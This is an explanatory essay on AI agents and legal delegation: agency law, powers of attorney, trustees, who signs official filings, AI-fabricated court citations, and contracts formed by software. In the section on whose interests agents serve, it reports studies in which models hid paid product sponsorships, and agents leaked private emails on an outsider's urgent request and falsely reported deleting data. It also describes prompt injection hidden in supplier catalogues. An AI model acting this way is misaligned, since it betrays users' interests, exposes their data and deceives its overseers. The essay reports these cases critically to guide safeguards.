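# Should AI Agents Hold Delegated Legal Powers Without Rights of Their Own?

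## Legal powers, legal rights and acting for another

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as ordering or paying, without a person approving each one. Companies and individuals now use AI agents in dealings that have legal consequences, mainly to sign contracts, hold and spend funds, and file documents with courts, registries and tax offices. No legal system treats the software as a person, so an AI agent cannot own the money it spends or sue a supplier who fails to deliver. Its actions can still change the legal position of whoever set it up. People have acted for other people for centuries, and most of the vocabulary for judging this new arrangement comes from the law that governs them.

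Consumers already delegate purchases on a large scale. On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada. Muse is a personal AI agent that browses the web, sends email and books travel. By 21 October, more than 10 million people had set one up, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to get its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits.

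OpenAI's competing product, Dots, became available to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that it can also make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service through which US subscribers can approve those purchases. The software pays without access to the user's card details, and every purchase must pass a security check. This is a cautious kind of delegation, because a user who approves each purchase still decides whether to buy. The legal questions are harder when nobody reviews individual orders.

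### Powers and rights

A legal power is the ability to change someone's legal position, while a legal right is a claim that its holder can enforce against others. When a shop assistant sells a lamp, ownership passes from the shop's owner to the customer, and the shop's owner gains a claim to the price. The assistant has the legal power to make this change, although she does not own the lamp and has no legal right to it or to the money.

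The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld worked out this distinction in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1913). He complained that lawyers and judges used "right" for several different things, and he separated them by what each one means for the other party. This gave him four pairs, which the shop can illustrate.

| One side has | The other side has | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Right (claim) | Duty | The assistant can claim her wages; the owner must pay them |
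| Privilege | No-right | The assistant may enter the stockroom; the owner, having allowed it, cannot complain |
| Power | Liability | The assistant can sell a lamp; the owner is exposed to losing it |
| Immunity | Disability | The owner keeps his lamps whatever a passer-by signs; the passer-by cannot sell them |

"Liability" here means exposure to a change in one's legal position, without necessarily involving debt or fault. Hohfeld illustrates it with a Virginia statute that made certain men "liable" to serve as jurors. Such a man had no duty to sit on a jury until the court officers and the parties to a case took the steps that imposed one. The shop owner is in the same position towards customers, since he owes them no lamp until his assistant agrees a sale.

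Hohfeld also separates a legal power from the physical ability to do the act, and both from permission to do it. A landowner who has promised a neighbour never to sell to a certain buyer can still make a valid sale to that buyer, although doing so breaks the promise. Similarly, an AI agent with a saved card number has the technical means to pay, but whether its user permitted a given payment and whether the resulting purchase binds the user are separate questions.

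Powers also differ in who benefits from them. Suppose someone offers to sell land worth $15,000 for $10,000. The person who receives the offer has a power to create a contract by accepting, and Hohfeld values that power at about $5,000, since its holder may use it for personal gain. The shop assistant's power has no such value to her, because she holds it for the owner. Hohfeld describes all agency as a grant of powers to another person by the principal, who takes on the matching liabilities. The powers may include making contracts in the principal's name, transferring property, or discharging a debt owed to the principal.

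The assistant's power to sell does not depend on her claim to wages, which comes from her employment contract. A friend who minds the shop for an afternoon as a favour has the same power and no claim to wages. So a power needs no matching right in the same transaction. But the assistant and the friend are both people who have plenty of other rights, and Hohfeld explains powers by reference to facts under the "volitional control" of human beings. His scheme leaves open whether something with no rights at all can hold a power, and it has no bearing on whether AI systems ought to have rights.

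### Principal and legal agent

A legal person is a human being or organisation that the law allows to have rights and duties, own property and be sued. A company is a legal person, but it must act through people. A principal is the person or company for whom someone acts and whom the act binds. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for a principal, under the principal's control and with duties to the principal. The counterparty is the outsider they deal with.

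The standard American definition appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which sets out judge-made rules. The Institute is a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, and its Restatements are not legislation. But according to *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025), its three Restatements of agency, the first from 1933, have substantially shaped agency law in the United States.

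Under the definition of agency, the principal must show that she wants another person to act for her, and that person must agree. Their consent may be informal or implied, as Kleinberger (2011) notes in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, so neither needs to use the word "agency" or write anything down. A shop owner can consent by handing an assistant the key to the till, and the assistant can consent by taking it. The assistant must also act on the owner's behalf. A trader who buys the shop's lamps and resells them for his own profit is a customer, not an agent. Finally, the principal must have control, which includes the right to give instructions along the way and to end the relationship. Many people who provide services do not meet this definition.

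When all the elements are present, the person acting for another owes a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to be loyal and careful. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who sends a legal agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the agent finds them for $9,000, he may not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. He must also stay within his authority and follow lawful instructions.

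Agency also affects outsiders. What a legal agent learns on the job generally counts as the principal's own knowledge in dealings with third parties, a rule that DeMott and Tan think people tend to overlook. If a supplier tells the shop's buyer that a batch of lamps has faulty wiring, the owner cannot easily plead ignorance later.

Under the American Law Institute's rule, any person can ordinarily be given the power to affect another's legal relations. The person's own legal capacity determines only the extent of their duties and liabilities. A teenager too young to make a binding contract of her own can therefore sell a lamp on its owner's behalf. This is a fairly close human parallel to holding a power without the usual responsibilities, but the rule refers to a "person", and lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent, which may not be able to give assent, can fill the role.

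### How far authority reaches

Authority determines which of a legal agent's acts bind the principal. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent, in words or by implication. An owner who tells his assistant to sell any lamp at the ticket price has given her actual authority to do that.

Instructions never cover everything, so an agent's actual authority includes some implied authority. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a manager who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone before she can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. She probably had authority to choose the most expensive option, because the test is what a person in her position could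 reasonably believe the manager wanted, and he had stressed urgency and never mentioned cost. In another version of their example, the principal caps the price at $100, and an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

Apparent authority is the power an outsider reasonably believes an agent has because of what the principal said or did. Suppose a shop owner privately tells his assistant not to sell the display lamps, then leaves her alone at the till, and a customer buys one. The sale binds the owner even though she disobeyed, because putting her at the till gave the customer good reason to believe she could sell the lamp. If she told a stranger at a trade fair that she could sell the shop's delivery van, her claim alone would not give her apparent authority, though DeMott and Tan allow for cases where the principal has made the agent the only point of contact. They find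 that apparent authority decides many disputes. This is understandable, since the counterparty often has no way to know what passed in private between principal and agent.

Powers of attorney and trusts are two formal arrangements that recur alongside ordinary agency. A power of attorney is a document by which one person authorises another to act for them in stated matters. In a trust, one person, the trustee, owns property but must manage it for the benefit of others. Someone acting under a power of attorney can therefore spend money that still belongs to the principal, while a trustee must be able to own the money.

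### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists use the word "agent" much more broadly. Desai and Riedl quote a textbook account in which a rational agent takes in information about its surroundings and selects the action expected to score best on some performance measure. A chess program and a robot vacuum cleaner both fit this definition, which doesn't require an agent to consent to its task. According to Desai and Riedl, an agent in computer science is a tool that adds to what its user can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality.

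Agency law and computer science both need a way to handle gaps, because a principal cannot spell out every instruction and a programmer cannot spell out every objective. But Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the software has a deal with that seller. The AI agent has met the stated objective, but a human legal agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The usual sanctions are also missing, since a person who overspends can be made to repay but software has nothing to repay with.

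Calling software an "AI agent" does not give it the legal role of an agent. DeMott and Tan warn that the legal definition does not necessarily cover things that people call "agents" in commerce or in other academic fields. Rachel Leow, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, considers existing legal definitions too imprecise and proposes a better one based on what she calls the agent's "proxy power", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Leow on Agency in the Law* (2026).

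### A furniture retailer and its AI agent

A hypothetical furniture retail company lets an AI agent order stock, but only from approved suppliers. The agent may spend up to $5,000 per order and $40,000 per month, and no employee approves the individual orders.

A retailer's AI agent orders $4,800 worth of chairs from an approved supplier. If the order is binding, the retailer has a right to the chairs and a duty to pay for them, and the supplier has a duty to provide them and a right to be paid. The order gives the agent no rights or duties. If the agent then pays from the retailer's bank account, it spends the retailer's money and never owns it. Permission to order the chairs plausibly includes permission to arrange their delivery, but it does not include permission to prepare the retailer's tax return, which the retailer would have to give separately.

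The limits leave gaps, even though they look exact. Eight orders of $5,000 use up the month's allowance, after which even a $50 order breaks the rules. Two $3,000 orders to the same supplier within an hour break neither limit, although the retailer may well have wanted a person to look at any $6,000 purchase. If the AI agent orders $6,200 worth of tables, it exceeds what the retailer permitted, but the supplier may never have heard of the limits and may have seen months of orders from the same account, all honoured and paid on time.

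## Which offices and filings are reserved for people

The furniture retailer can delegate its stock orders to an AI agent because no rule reserves buying chairs for people. Other powers are harder to delegate. Some belong to an office that only a person can hold, such as trustee or company director. Others take effect through a document that somebody must sign, and the signer is responsible for its contents. Anyone setting up a delegation should check for both restrictions before working out spending limits, because limits can't make a void appointment valid.

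### Powers of attorney

An American who wants someone else to run her finances usually signs a power of attorney. State law sets the rules, and many states have based theirs on the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers, judges, legislators and professors, drafted the act as a model for states. A state can change the text when it enacts it, so the local version is the one to check.

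Under the Act, an agent is "a person granted authority to act for a principal". A person may be an individual, a corporation, a trust, a partnership, a government body or "any other legal or commercial entity". Software is none of these. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, also reads the Restatement of agency law as requiring principals and agents to be persons. A power of attorney that named Meta's Muse would therefore not appoint an agent. One that named Meta could, if Meta accepted, because Meta is a corporation.

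The definition of a principal is narrower still and covers only individuals. The furniture company cannot use the Act and must delegate through its officers, employees and contracts, under ordinary agency law. Its owner can use the Act for her own affairs. Suppose she expects to spend two months in hospital and gives her sister a power of attorney over her personal finances. She must sign the document herself or direct another individual to sign it in her presence. Unless the document provides otherwise, the power continues if she loses the ability to manage her affairs. This default explains much of the rest of the Act, since the commissioners expected legal agents to sometimes act when the principal could not watch them.

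The sister accepts the role by starting to perform it, for example by paying a bill. NCCUSL treats acceptance as the start of her fiduciary duties. It cites the legal scholar Karen Boxx, who argues that such duties should bind only someone who knows of the role and is able to accept responsibility. An AI agent can pay the same bill, but it has no means of taking on responsibility.

Section 114 sets out the duties. The owner cannot waive three of them:

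- to follow her reasonable expectations as far as the sister knows them, and otherwise to act in her best interest
- to act in good faith, which the Act defines as "honesty in fact"
- to stay within the authority that the document grants

Other duties apply unless the document changes them. The sister must be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that would make her less impartial, and act with the care and competence that legal agents ordinarily show in similar circumstances. She must keep a record of every receipt and payment, cooperate with whoever makes the owner's health-care decisions, and try to preserve the owner's estate plan. If the owner asks for the records, she has 30 days to produce them or explain in writing why she needs up to 30 more.

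An AI agent could do parts of this job well, such as logging every payment, and a bank can block transfers that fall outside its permissions. But the duties depend on someone being able to enforce them. Under section 116, the owner, her spouse, her parents or her descendants can ask a court to review the sister's conduct. Section 115 lets the owner excuse breaches in advance, except those committed dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference to the owner's interests. Giving the post to something that no court can hold liable would excuse every breach, including those the commissioners refused to let an owner excuse.

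A principal can grant authority in sweeping terms, covering everything she could do herself. Even then, section 201 holds back certain acts, which a legal agent may do only if the document expressly grants the authority:

- creating, amending, revoking or terminating a trust that operates during the principal's lifetime
- making a gift
- creating or changing rights of survivorship, which decide who takes shared property when one owner dies
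- creating or changing a beneficiary designation, such as the one on a life insurance policy
- delegating the authority to someone else
- waiving the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity
- exercising fiduciary powers that the principal holds and may delegate
- disclaiming property, for example by refusing an inheritance (states may leave this one out)

NCCUSL chose these acts because they can drain the principal's property or change who inherits it. The Act also bars legal agents who are not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant from making gifts to themselves unless the document allows it. The sister is none of these, so the bar would apply to her even if she had authority to make gifts.

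No such list applies by default when people give an AI agent broad access to their accounts. "Manage my finances" is close to a general grant, and a payment to a relative looks to the bank like any other payment. Even without a power of attorney, Section 201 is a useful guide to which permissions a user should switch off or keep for herself.

The restriction on further delegation is hard to apply to software. Suppose the sister lets an AI agent decide which of the owner's shares to sell. If the software is only her tool, she has delegated nothing and its choices count as hers. If it is exercising her authority, she needs an express grant, and even that may not help, because the Act provides for delegation only to another "person". Section 114(g) protects a legal agent from liability for the mistakes of a person she selected and monitored with care, so on a plain reading it does not protect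 her when her software makes the mistake. She would be safer hiring an investment manager, as section 203 allows, because the manager is a person, even though he may well use an AI system himself.

Banks also have reasons to prefer a power of attorney that names a person. The Act protects a bank that relies in good faith on a power of attorney that the principal has acknowledged before a notary. A bank that refuses one without a valid reason risks a court order and legal costs. Before accepting, the bank may ask the legal agent to certify facts about the power under penalty of perjury. Software cannot do this, and a bank that refused a power of attorney appointing software would probably face little risk under the rule against refusal.

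### Trustees

Trusteeship is another obstacle for AI systems, because a trustee holds the trust's bank account or land in the trustee's own name. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that AI systems cannot assent, hold property, take on fiduciary obligations or act as trustees, because they lack legal personality. He draws on agency law in the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). If someone named an AI system as trustee, a court would probably appoint a human or corporate trustee instead, since courts ordinarily replace a trustee rather than let a trust fail.

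Reyes (2024) is more optimistic in *Trust Law and AI*, and thinks AI should be able to serve as trustee of an express trust, meaning one that somebody sets up deliberately. He argues that AI would be cheaper and more consistent than a human trustee, that human "protectors" could assist it, and that contractual remedies could deal with programming errors. Brown replies in *AI and trusteeship* that none of this gives AI legal personality or relieves trustees of their duties. Brown is right about current law, because a protector can supervise a trustee but cannot give software the legal capacity to own a house. Reyes's suggestions make more sense as proposals for legislation.

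Brown writes about English law, where trustees originally could not delegate at all. The Trustee Act 2000 now lets them appoint agents, nominees, custodians and asset managers, but he argues that it assumes these delegates are legal persons who can bear responsibility. He therefore limits AI systems to operational tasks, such as keeping accounts, monitoring investments or finding the best price for a property. A human must make the discretionary decisions, such as whether to sue a debtor or turn down the highest bid because the bidder looks unlikely to complete. English trustees must also obtain investment advice, and on Brown's reading it has to come from a licensed adviser, so an AI system's output cannot replace it.

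*Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987) illustrates the sort of discretion he has in mind. A trust held 999 of the 1,000 shares in a hotel company, and a beneficiary who had inherited a 46/80 interest in them asked the trustee to transfer his portion, about 574 shares. That would have given him control of the company. Because a controlling block is worth more per share than a minority holding, he would have received more than 46/80 of the value. The court had the shares sold on the open market instead.

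Brown's weaker argument is that decisions like this are beyond AI's current capabilities. The premium for control is a standard idea in company valuation, and a system that can find the ruling can apply it. His stronger argument is legal and does not depend on how capable the software is. A trustee who had handed over the 574 shares would have been accountable to the other beneficiaries and could have had to compensate them for their loss, while a program that gave the same bad advice would have neither obligation.

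English trustees also do not have to disclose their reasons for a discretionary decision, a rule that Brown traces to *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964). Beneficiaries have to trust that the trustee has good reasons, but a trustee who follows a recommendation he cannot explain does not have any reasons for the decision.

Accountability can disappear more easily under American law. According to FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, 47 states allow directed trusts, in which an outside "trust director" controls particular functions, such as investment. In many of them the director need not be a fiduciary, and the law excuses the trustee for following the director's instructions. If that director relies on an AI system and makes a disastrous investment, there may be no one who owed the beneficiaries a duty over it. Delaware also lets a trust's terms excuse trustees for everything short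 of wilful misconduct, which it defines narrowly. Anyone who wants AI-led investing in a directed trust should write a fiduciary duty into the director's appointment, because the default rules may not impose one.

### Appointing a person who uses an AI agent

In both settings, the owner can lawfully appoint her sister or a trust company, and the appointee can use an AI agent for the routine work while remaining answerable for all of it. Under a power of attorney, the sister might have the software pay utility bills, sort receipts and flag an insurance renewal. She would decide herself whether to sell the owner's flat and whether to continue the birthday gifts the owner used to give.

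The risk is that the person becomes a formality. Zhaoyi Li, a legal scholar whose work on company boards Brown discusses, warns of a "superdirector" effect, in which directors rely so heavily on an AI system that it interferes with their deliberation. Asking a person to approve every step does not solve this. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of a paper on AI agents and fiduciary duty, calls constant review infeasible because people delegate to avoid it. It also warns that providers can demand approvals after the event to recast the software's mistakes as the user's decisions.

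Sorting decisions by type works better than reviewing them all. The appointee can leave recurring payments to the software and require it to send her anything on the section 201 list, any sale of major property, and any choice between beneficiaries, along with the facts and the alternatives. A fair test is whether she could defend the decision to a court without mentioning what the software recommended.

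### Whose interests the AI agent serves

Someone who relies on an AI agent in this way also relies on the companies behind it. Agency law assumes that one principal instructs one legal agent, but Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that several parties shape an AI agent's conduct. One company trains the model, another may host it under its own policies, and a developer adds standing instructions and tools. The user then makes a request, usually without being able to see or alter what the others have done.

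Providers can use this position to favour themselves. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models that recommended products to customers. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, concealed the sponsorship, and promoted payday loans when the operator's standing instructions called for it. They did this by leaving out information and choosing what to show, without lying outright, so a customer would have had little chance of noticing.

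Outsiders can also turn an AI agent against its user without bribing it. The software receives its user's instructions and the text of a stranger's email through the same channel, and cannot reliably distinguish which has authority. Cheong and colleagues describe another study, in which Shapira and colleagues saw AI agents disclose 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and Social Security numbers after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. In one case, the software identified the need to consult its owner before carrying out an outsider's request, but carried it out anyway. In another, someone gained administrator access just by using a false display name.

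The furniture retailer's limits would not stop either problem. An approved supplier could pay the developer for better placement, or hide an instruction in its online catalogue for AI buyers to choose the more expensive chairs. Each order would still be under $5,000 and go to an approved supplier.

Several parties shape an AI agent, but that alone does not settle whether it can be loyal. A human legal agent owes obedience only to lawful instructions, so a developer who trains software to refuse to commit fraud has not made it less loyal than an honest bookkeeper. Cheong and colleagues themselves warn that software devoted entirely to its user, with no safety rules from its maker, could be dangerous. Human legal agents often have employers too. An estate agent takes orders from her firm as well as her client, and the law deals with this by making the firm answerable to the client. An agent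 breaches loyalty by using its position to serve someone else's interest without the principal's consent, as when software earns its developer a hidden commission.

The comparison with the estate agent suggests that the company providing the software should be the legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* reaches the same conclusion for services that represent clients, using the example of a fictitious literary agency that uses AI to pitch manuscripts. The draft first considers treating the software as a subagent, someone whom a legal agent appoints to help serve the principal. It rejects this because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of whoever appointed it. Software has no assets to pay damages with, and its developer's instructions override the user's.

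A practical weakness of making the provider the legal agent is that providers write the contracts and can use them to narrow their own fiduciary duties. Courts generally allow this, and few users read the terms, let alone negotiate them. Legislators have intervened in some occupations. California, for instance, licenses talent agencies and forbids them to split fees with the employers they deal with. The draft finds no comparable statutes for most of the work that AI agents do, such as managing email or representing a seller.

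Desai and Riedl are more constructive. They use agency law to identify where AI agents are likely to go wrong, then ask how computer science can fix it. Some of the failures look fixable, since better models may follow instructions more reliably and resist planted text. But better models won't remove the developer's commercial interests, so the retailer has to deal with those through contracts and testing. It can require the provider to disclose any payment from a supplier and to give notice before changing the standing instructions. It can also occasionally offer the AI agent identical chairs at different prices and see which it buys.

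The person in charge should also check the software's account of its own work. Shapira and colleagues recorded an AI agent telling a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they remained in the text of the current session. The sister should therefore read the owner's bank statement as well as the software's summary.

### Who signs official filings, and what the signature certifies

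Courts, tax offices and registries mostly do not care who drafted a document, but they want a person to vouch for it. The main American rules are these:

| Filing | Who signs | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court paper | A lawyer in the case, or the party personally if she has no lawyer | After reasonable inquiry, that the paper has a proper purpose, its legal arguments are tenable and its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them |
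| Federal tax return | The taxpayer; for a corporation, an officer with authority to sign | Under penalties of perjury, that the return is true, correct and complete to the best of the signer's knowledge |
| Patent papers | A registered patent practitioner, or an individual applicant; inventors sign their own oath or declaration | Much the same as in court; inventors also state that they believe themselves to be original inventors |
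| Delaware corporation's registry filing | Usually an authorised officer | Under penalties of perjury, that the filing is the corporation's act and that its facts are true |

These certifications are statements about what someone knows, believes or has checked. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs court papers, requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing, but doesn't require her to be right. Although an AI agent can do most of the research, the signer must have done enough herself to make the statement honestly.

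Being a legal person is not always enough either. The furniture company can own property and sue, but federal courts allow a corporation to appear only through a lawyer, and the US Patent and Trademark Office requires a practitioner's signature on papers that an organisation submits. Under a power of attorney, section 203 of the Uniform Act authorises the owner's sister to bring claims and hire a lawyer, but it does not license her to practise law. NCCUSL dropped the older term "attorney in fact" partly because the public thought it meant a lawyer.

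The sister has more freedom with ordinary official paperwork. Section 203 lets her prepare, sign and file documents that protect the owner's interests under a statute or regulation, and speak to officials on the owner's behalf. The commissioners included this to reduce the need for special government forms, but the Act does not govern those forms, and some agencies require their own. A representative appointed on the Internal Revenue Service's form must be an individual with one of the qualifications it lists. Under the Service's rules, a legal agent can sign an individual's income tax return only in limited situations, such as illness or a long absence from the country.

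Companies face restrictions on who may run them as well as on who may sign their filings. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Rhee defends the principle behind such rules in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, arguing that a business should not be run by a person who isn't subject to duty and accountability, or by an autonomous thing that can't be. Even Delaware's draft bill for companies with an AI manager would have a human or corporate member sign filings.

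Electronic filing makes it harder to distinguish signing from pressing a button. Under the Uniform Act, signing means attaching a symbol or process to a record "with present intent to authenticate or adopt" it. A program can attach the symbol, but a person has to supply the intent. In the federal courts, a filing made through a lawyer's account, with her authorisation and her name on the signature block, counts as her signature. If she has authorised an AI agent to submit papers through her account, each one carries her certification, whether or not she has read it. If she has not, the agent may be technically able to file but has no authority from her, which illustrates Hohfeld's distinction between physical ability and legal power.

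Identity systems stop software from obtaining an account of its own. The Patent and Trademark Office gives accounts only to natural persons, and told practitioners in April 2024 that AI tools could not have one. The Internal Revenue Service typically checks the identity of online account holders with a government photo ID and a selfie. In Britain, new company directors have had to verify their identity with the companies registry since November 2025. A person can still log in to these systems and let software take over the session, but this often breaches the system's terms and makes it harder to show later who approved what. It is safer for the AI agent to prepare the filing and for the person to log in, read it and submit it.

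### What courts do about invented citations

For several years, people have been signing court filings that software wrote. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material made up by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

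Most of these decisions involve people without lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers has grown quickly, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Other countries have the same problem on a smaller scale. Law360 Canada (2026) found 211 non-existent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. In one British immigration case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer's papers contained one invented case and misrepresented four real ones, which led to a referral to the lawyer's professional regulator.

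These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble or how many false citations went unnoticed. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 that recorded a professional sanction and 158 that recorded a penalty or fee award of more than $1. The median sum was $3,000, only 69 entries reached $5,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in an Oregon case.

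Judges have punished lawyers for AI fabrications with more than small fines. A New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. With a sanction like that, a client can lose the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In Massachusetts, another federal judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute and made him pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. New Mexico's highest court also fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

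The signer's response after an error is found affects the penalty. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also suggested that prompt disclosure might have led to a lighter sanction. A Colorado lawyer who discovered the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, though he served only 90 days.

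A Delaware case shows that a lawyer who signs a brief can be held responsible for errors in it. Three lawyers were found to have broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, and a magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer, was not fined. He had accepted responsibility for the brief's errors even though he had received it at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

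A lawyer who uses a specialist research product is still responsible for checking its output. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used a research tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the Sixth Circuit warned that even tools from trusted suppliers carry a risk of error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research products. Newer products may make fewer errors, but the person who signs a filing has the same duty to check it.

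Courts disagree about whether the use of AI in filings requires new rules. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers throughout its territory to certify their use of AI, but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a certification requirement for two years, but only on a firm it had sanctioned. UNC Law Library mentions a change to one set of state court rules that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Where no special rule applies, the person who signs a filing already vouches for its citations.

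If a supplier delivers broken tables to the furniture retailer and refuses a refund, the AI agent can gather the orders, photographs and emails and draft a claim. The company's lawyer must then look up every case the draft cites, check its factual claims against the records, and sign it. The table below divides the work for the other acts in this section in the same way, assuming American law and a principal who has given the necessary permission.

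| Act | AI agent's role | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Order stock from approved suppliers | Perform | Set the limits and answer for the orders |
| Pay recurring bills under a power of attorney | Perform, as the human legal agent's tool | Hold the appointment and check the bank statements |
| Keep a trust's accounts and monitor its investments | Perform | Review the accounts and produce them for beneficiaries |
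| Draft a court paper | Prepare only | Verify the citations and facts, then sign: a lawyer, or an unrepresented party |
| Complete a tax return | Prepare only | Examine it and sign under penalties of perjury |
| Draft patent papers or a company registry filing | Prepare only | Check and sign as practitioner, applicant or officer |
| Make a gift or change a beneficiary under a power of attorney | Prepare only | Confirm that the document expressly allows it, then decide |
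| Choose between a trust's beneficiaries | Prepare only | Decide, for reasons the trustee could defend |
| Become the agent under a power of attorney | Not do | Accept the appointment and its duties |
| Become a trustee | Not do | Own the property and owe the duties |
| Sit on a Delaware corporation's board | Not do | Serve as a director, in person |
| Swear an oath or certify a belief | Not do | Make the statement and bear the penalty if it is false |

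## Signing contracts through an AI agent

When the furniture retailer's AI agent orders chairs, the order is meant to create a contract, even if no employee knows about it until the chairs arrive. A contract ordinarily needs an offer from one side and an acceptance from the other. The supplier's online catalogue is usually just an invitation to make an offer. The AI agent's purchase order is the offer, and the supplier accepts it by confirming the order or shipping the goods. If the supplier also uses software to process orders, the order and confirmation may be exchanged within a second, before any human has read either.

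Businesses made contracts through automated systems long before AI agents existed. A car maker's stock system, for example, sends an order when parts run low, and the supplier's system confirms it if the quantity falls within preset bounds. These systems follow fixed rules, so it is easy to regard each order as a decision the car maker made when it wrote the rule. An AI agent picks the supplier, the quantity and sometimes the price, and its user often can't predict its choices. Lawyers broadly agree that its orders can bind the user but disagree about why, and the reason matters when an order goes wrong.

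### What American statutes settle

Two statutes remove the objection that a contract needs a human mind on each side at the moment of agreement. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, covers interstate and foreign trade. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

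The other statute, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is state law. NCCUSL, which also drafted the model act on powers of attorney, completed it a year before Congress acted. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and New York has its own statute. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. An AI agent that orders chairs fits this definition, but that does not make it an agent in the legal sense.

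Section 14 of UETA covers the retailer's situation. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or what terms resulted. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing it will complete the purchase. States have kept close to the model text, which Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* reproduces. NCCUSL addresses the worry that no human intended the contract by locating the intention earlier, in "the programing and use of the machine".

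UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could do only what its preset programming allowed. But they foresaw, in 1999, that software might learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. UETA's history therefore gives little support to a retailer's argument that its AI agent is too sophisticated to count as an electronic agent.

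UETA leaves most contract law unchanged. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show that agreement. It does not determine what the terms mean, whether they are fair or whether a mistake undoes the deal. A contract made by two programs can fail for any reason that would defeat a paper contract.

### Proving whose order it was

E-SIGN does not explain when an electronic agent's action is attributable to someone. Under Section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. NCCUSL's comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. In one of their examples, which closely resembles that of the furniture retailer, a computer issues a purchase order in its owner's name after receiving stock information. The purpose is to stop anyone from attributing the order to the machine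 instead of the person who runs it.

The supplier must still prove that the order came from the retailer's software rather than from someone using a stolen password. Section 9 allows any kind of evidence, including security procedures, identification numbers, cryptographic keys and the history of dealings between the two companies. A supplier that gives each customer its own key will be able to prove this much more easily than one that accepts any email signed with the retailer's name.

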